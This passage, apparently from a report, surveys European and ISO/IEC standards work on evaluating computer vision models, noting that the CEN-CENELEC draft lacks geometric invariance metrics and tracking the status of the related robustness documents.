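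There is not yet a finished European standard for such tests. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a draft from Europe's main standards organisations, covers the evaluation of computer vision systems. It warns that its metrics don't by themselves guarantee stable performance in every setting, and bases their choice and weighting on the intended use and the consequences of error. This is close to the definition of risk above. But the 39 evaluation methods it lists include no flip rate, consistency or invariance score. An annex on "regularity measures for image transformations" probably concerns aligning two images, where regularity usually means that the distortion is smooth.

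Some of the draft's rules would transfer easily to geometric tests. The draft requires every quantitative metric to be fully reproducible, and reports of calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, must state the number of bins. Reports of geometric tests would likewise need to state how borders and interpolation were handled. For comparing the outlines of two regions, the draft includes both the Hausdorff distance, which it describes as a worst-case measure sensitive to outliers, and a version based on the 95th percentile. Worst-case and quantile accuracy would be a similar pair of measures for geometric tests.

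The catalogue entry for the draft, CEN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives March 2027 as the publication date. It lists the draft as not harmonised under the EU's AI Act, so following it would not create a legal presumption of compliance. The draft leaves robustness to part 2 of a series on trustworthy AI, but that part appears to have changed its subject since. Its title in July was "Transparency", according to a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). Work on a separate part 5 about robustness began on 4 August 2026, according to the German standards body's project page, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

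International standards are further along but more general. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) covers formal methods, which can prove that a network is robust, and is meant to complement statistical testing. A companion document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, explains how to choose and apply statistical methods and is at the final draft stage. Its public summary specifies no geometric test or pass mark, so developers still have to choose and justify both.
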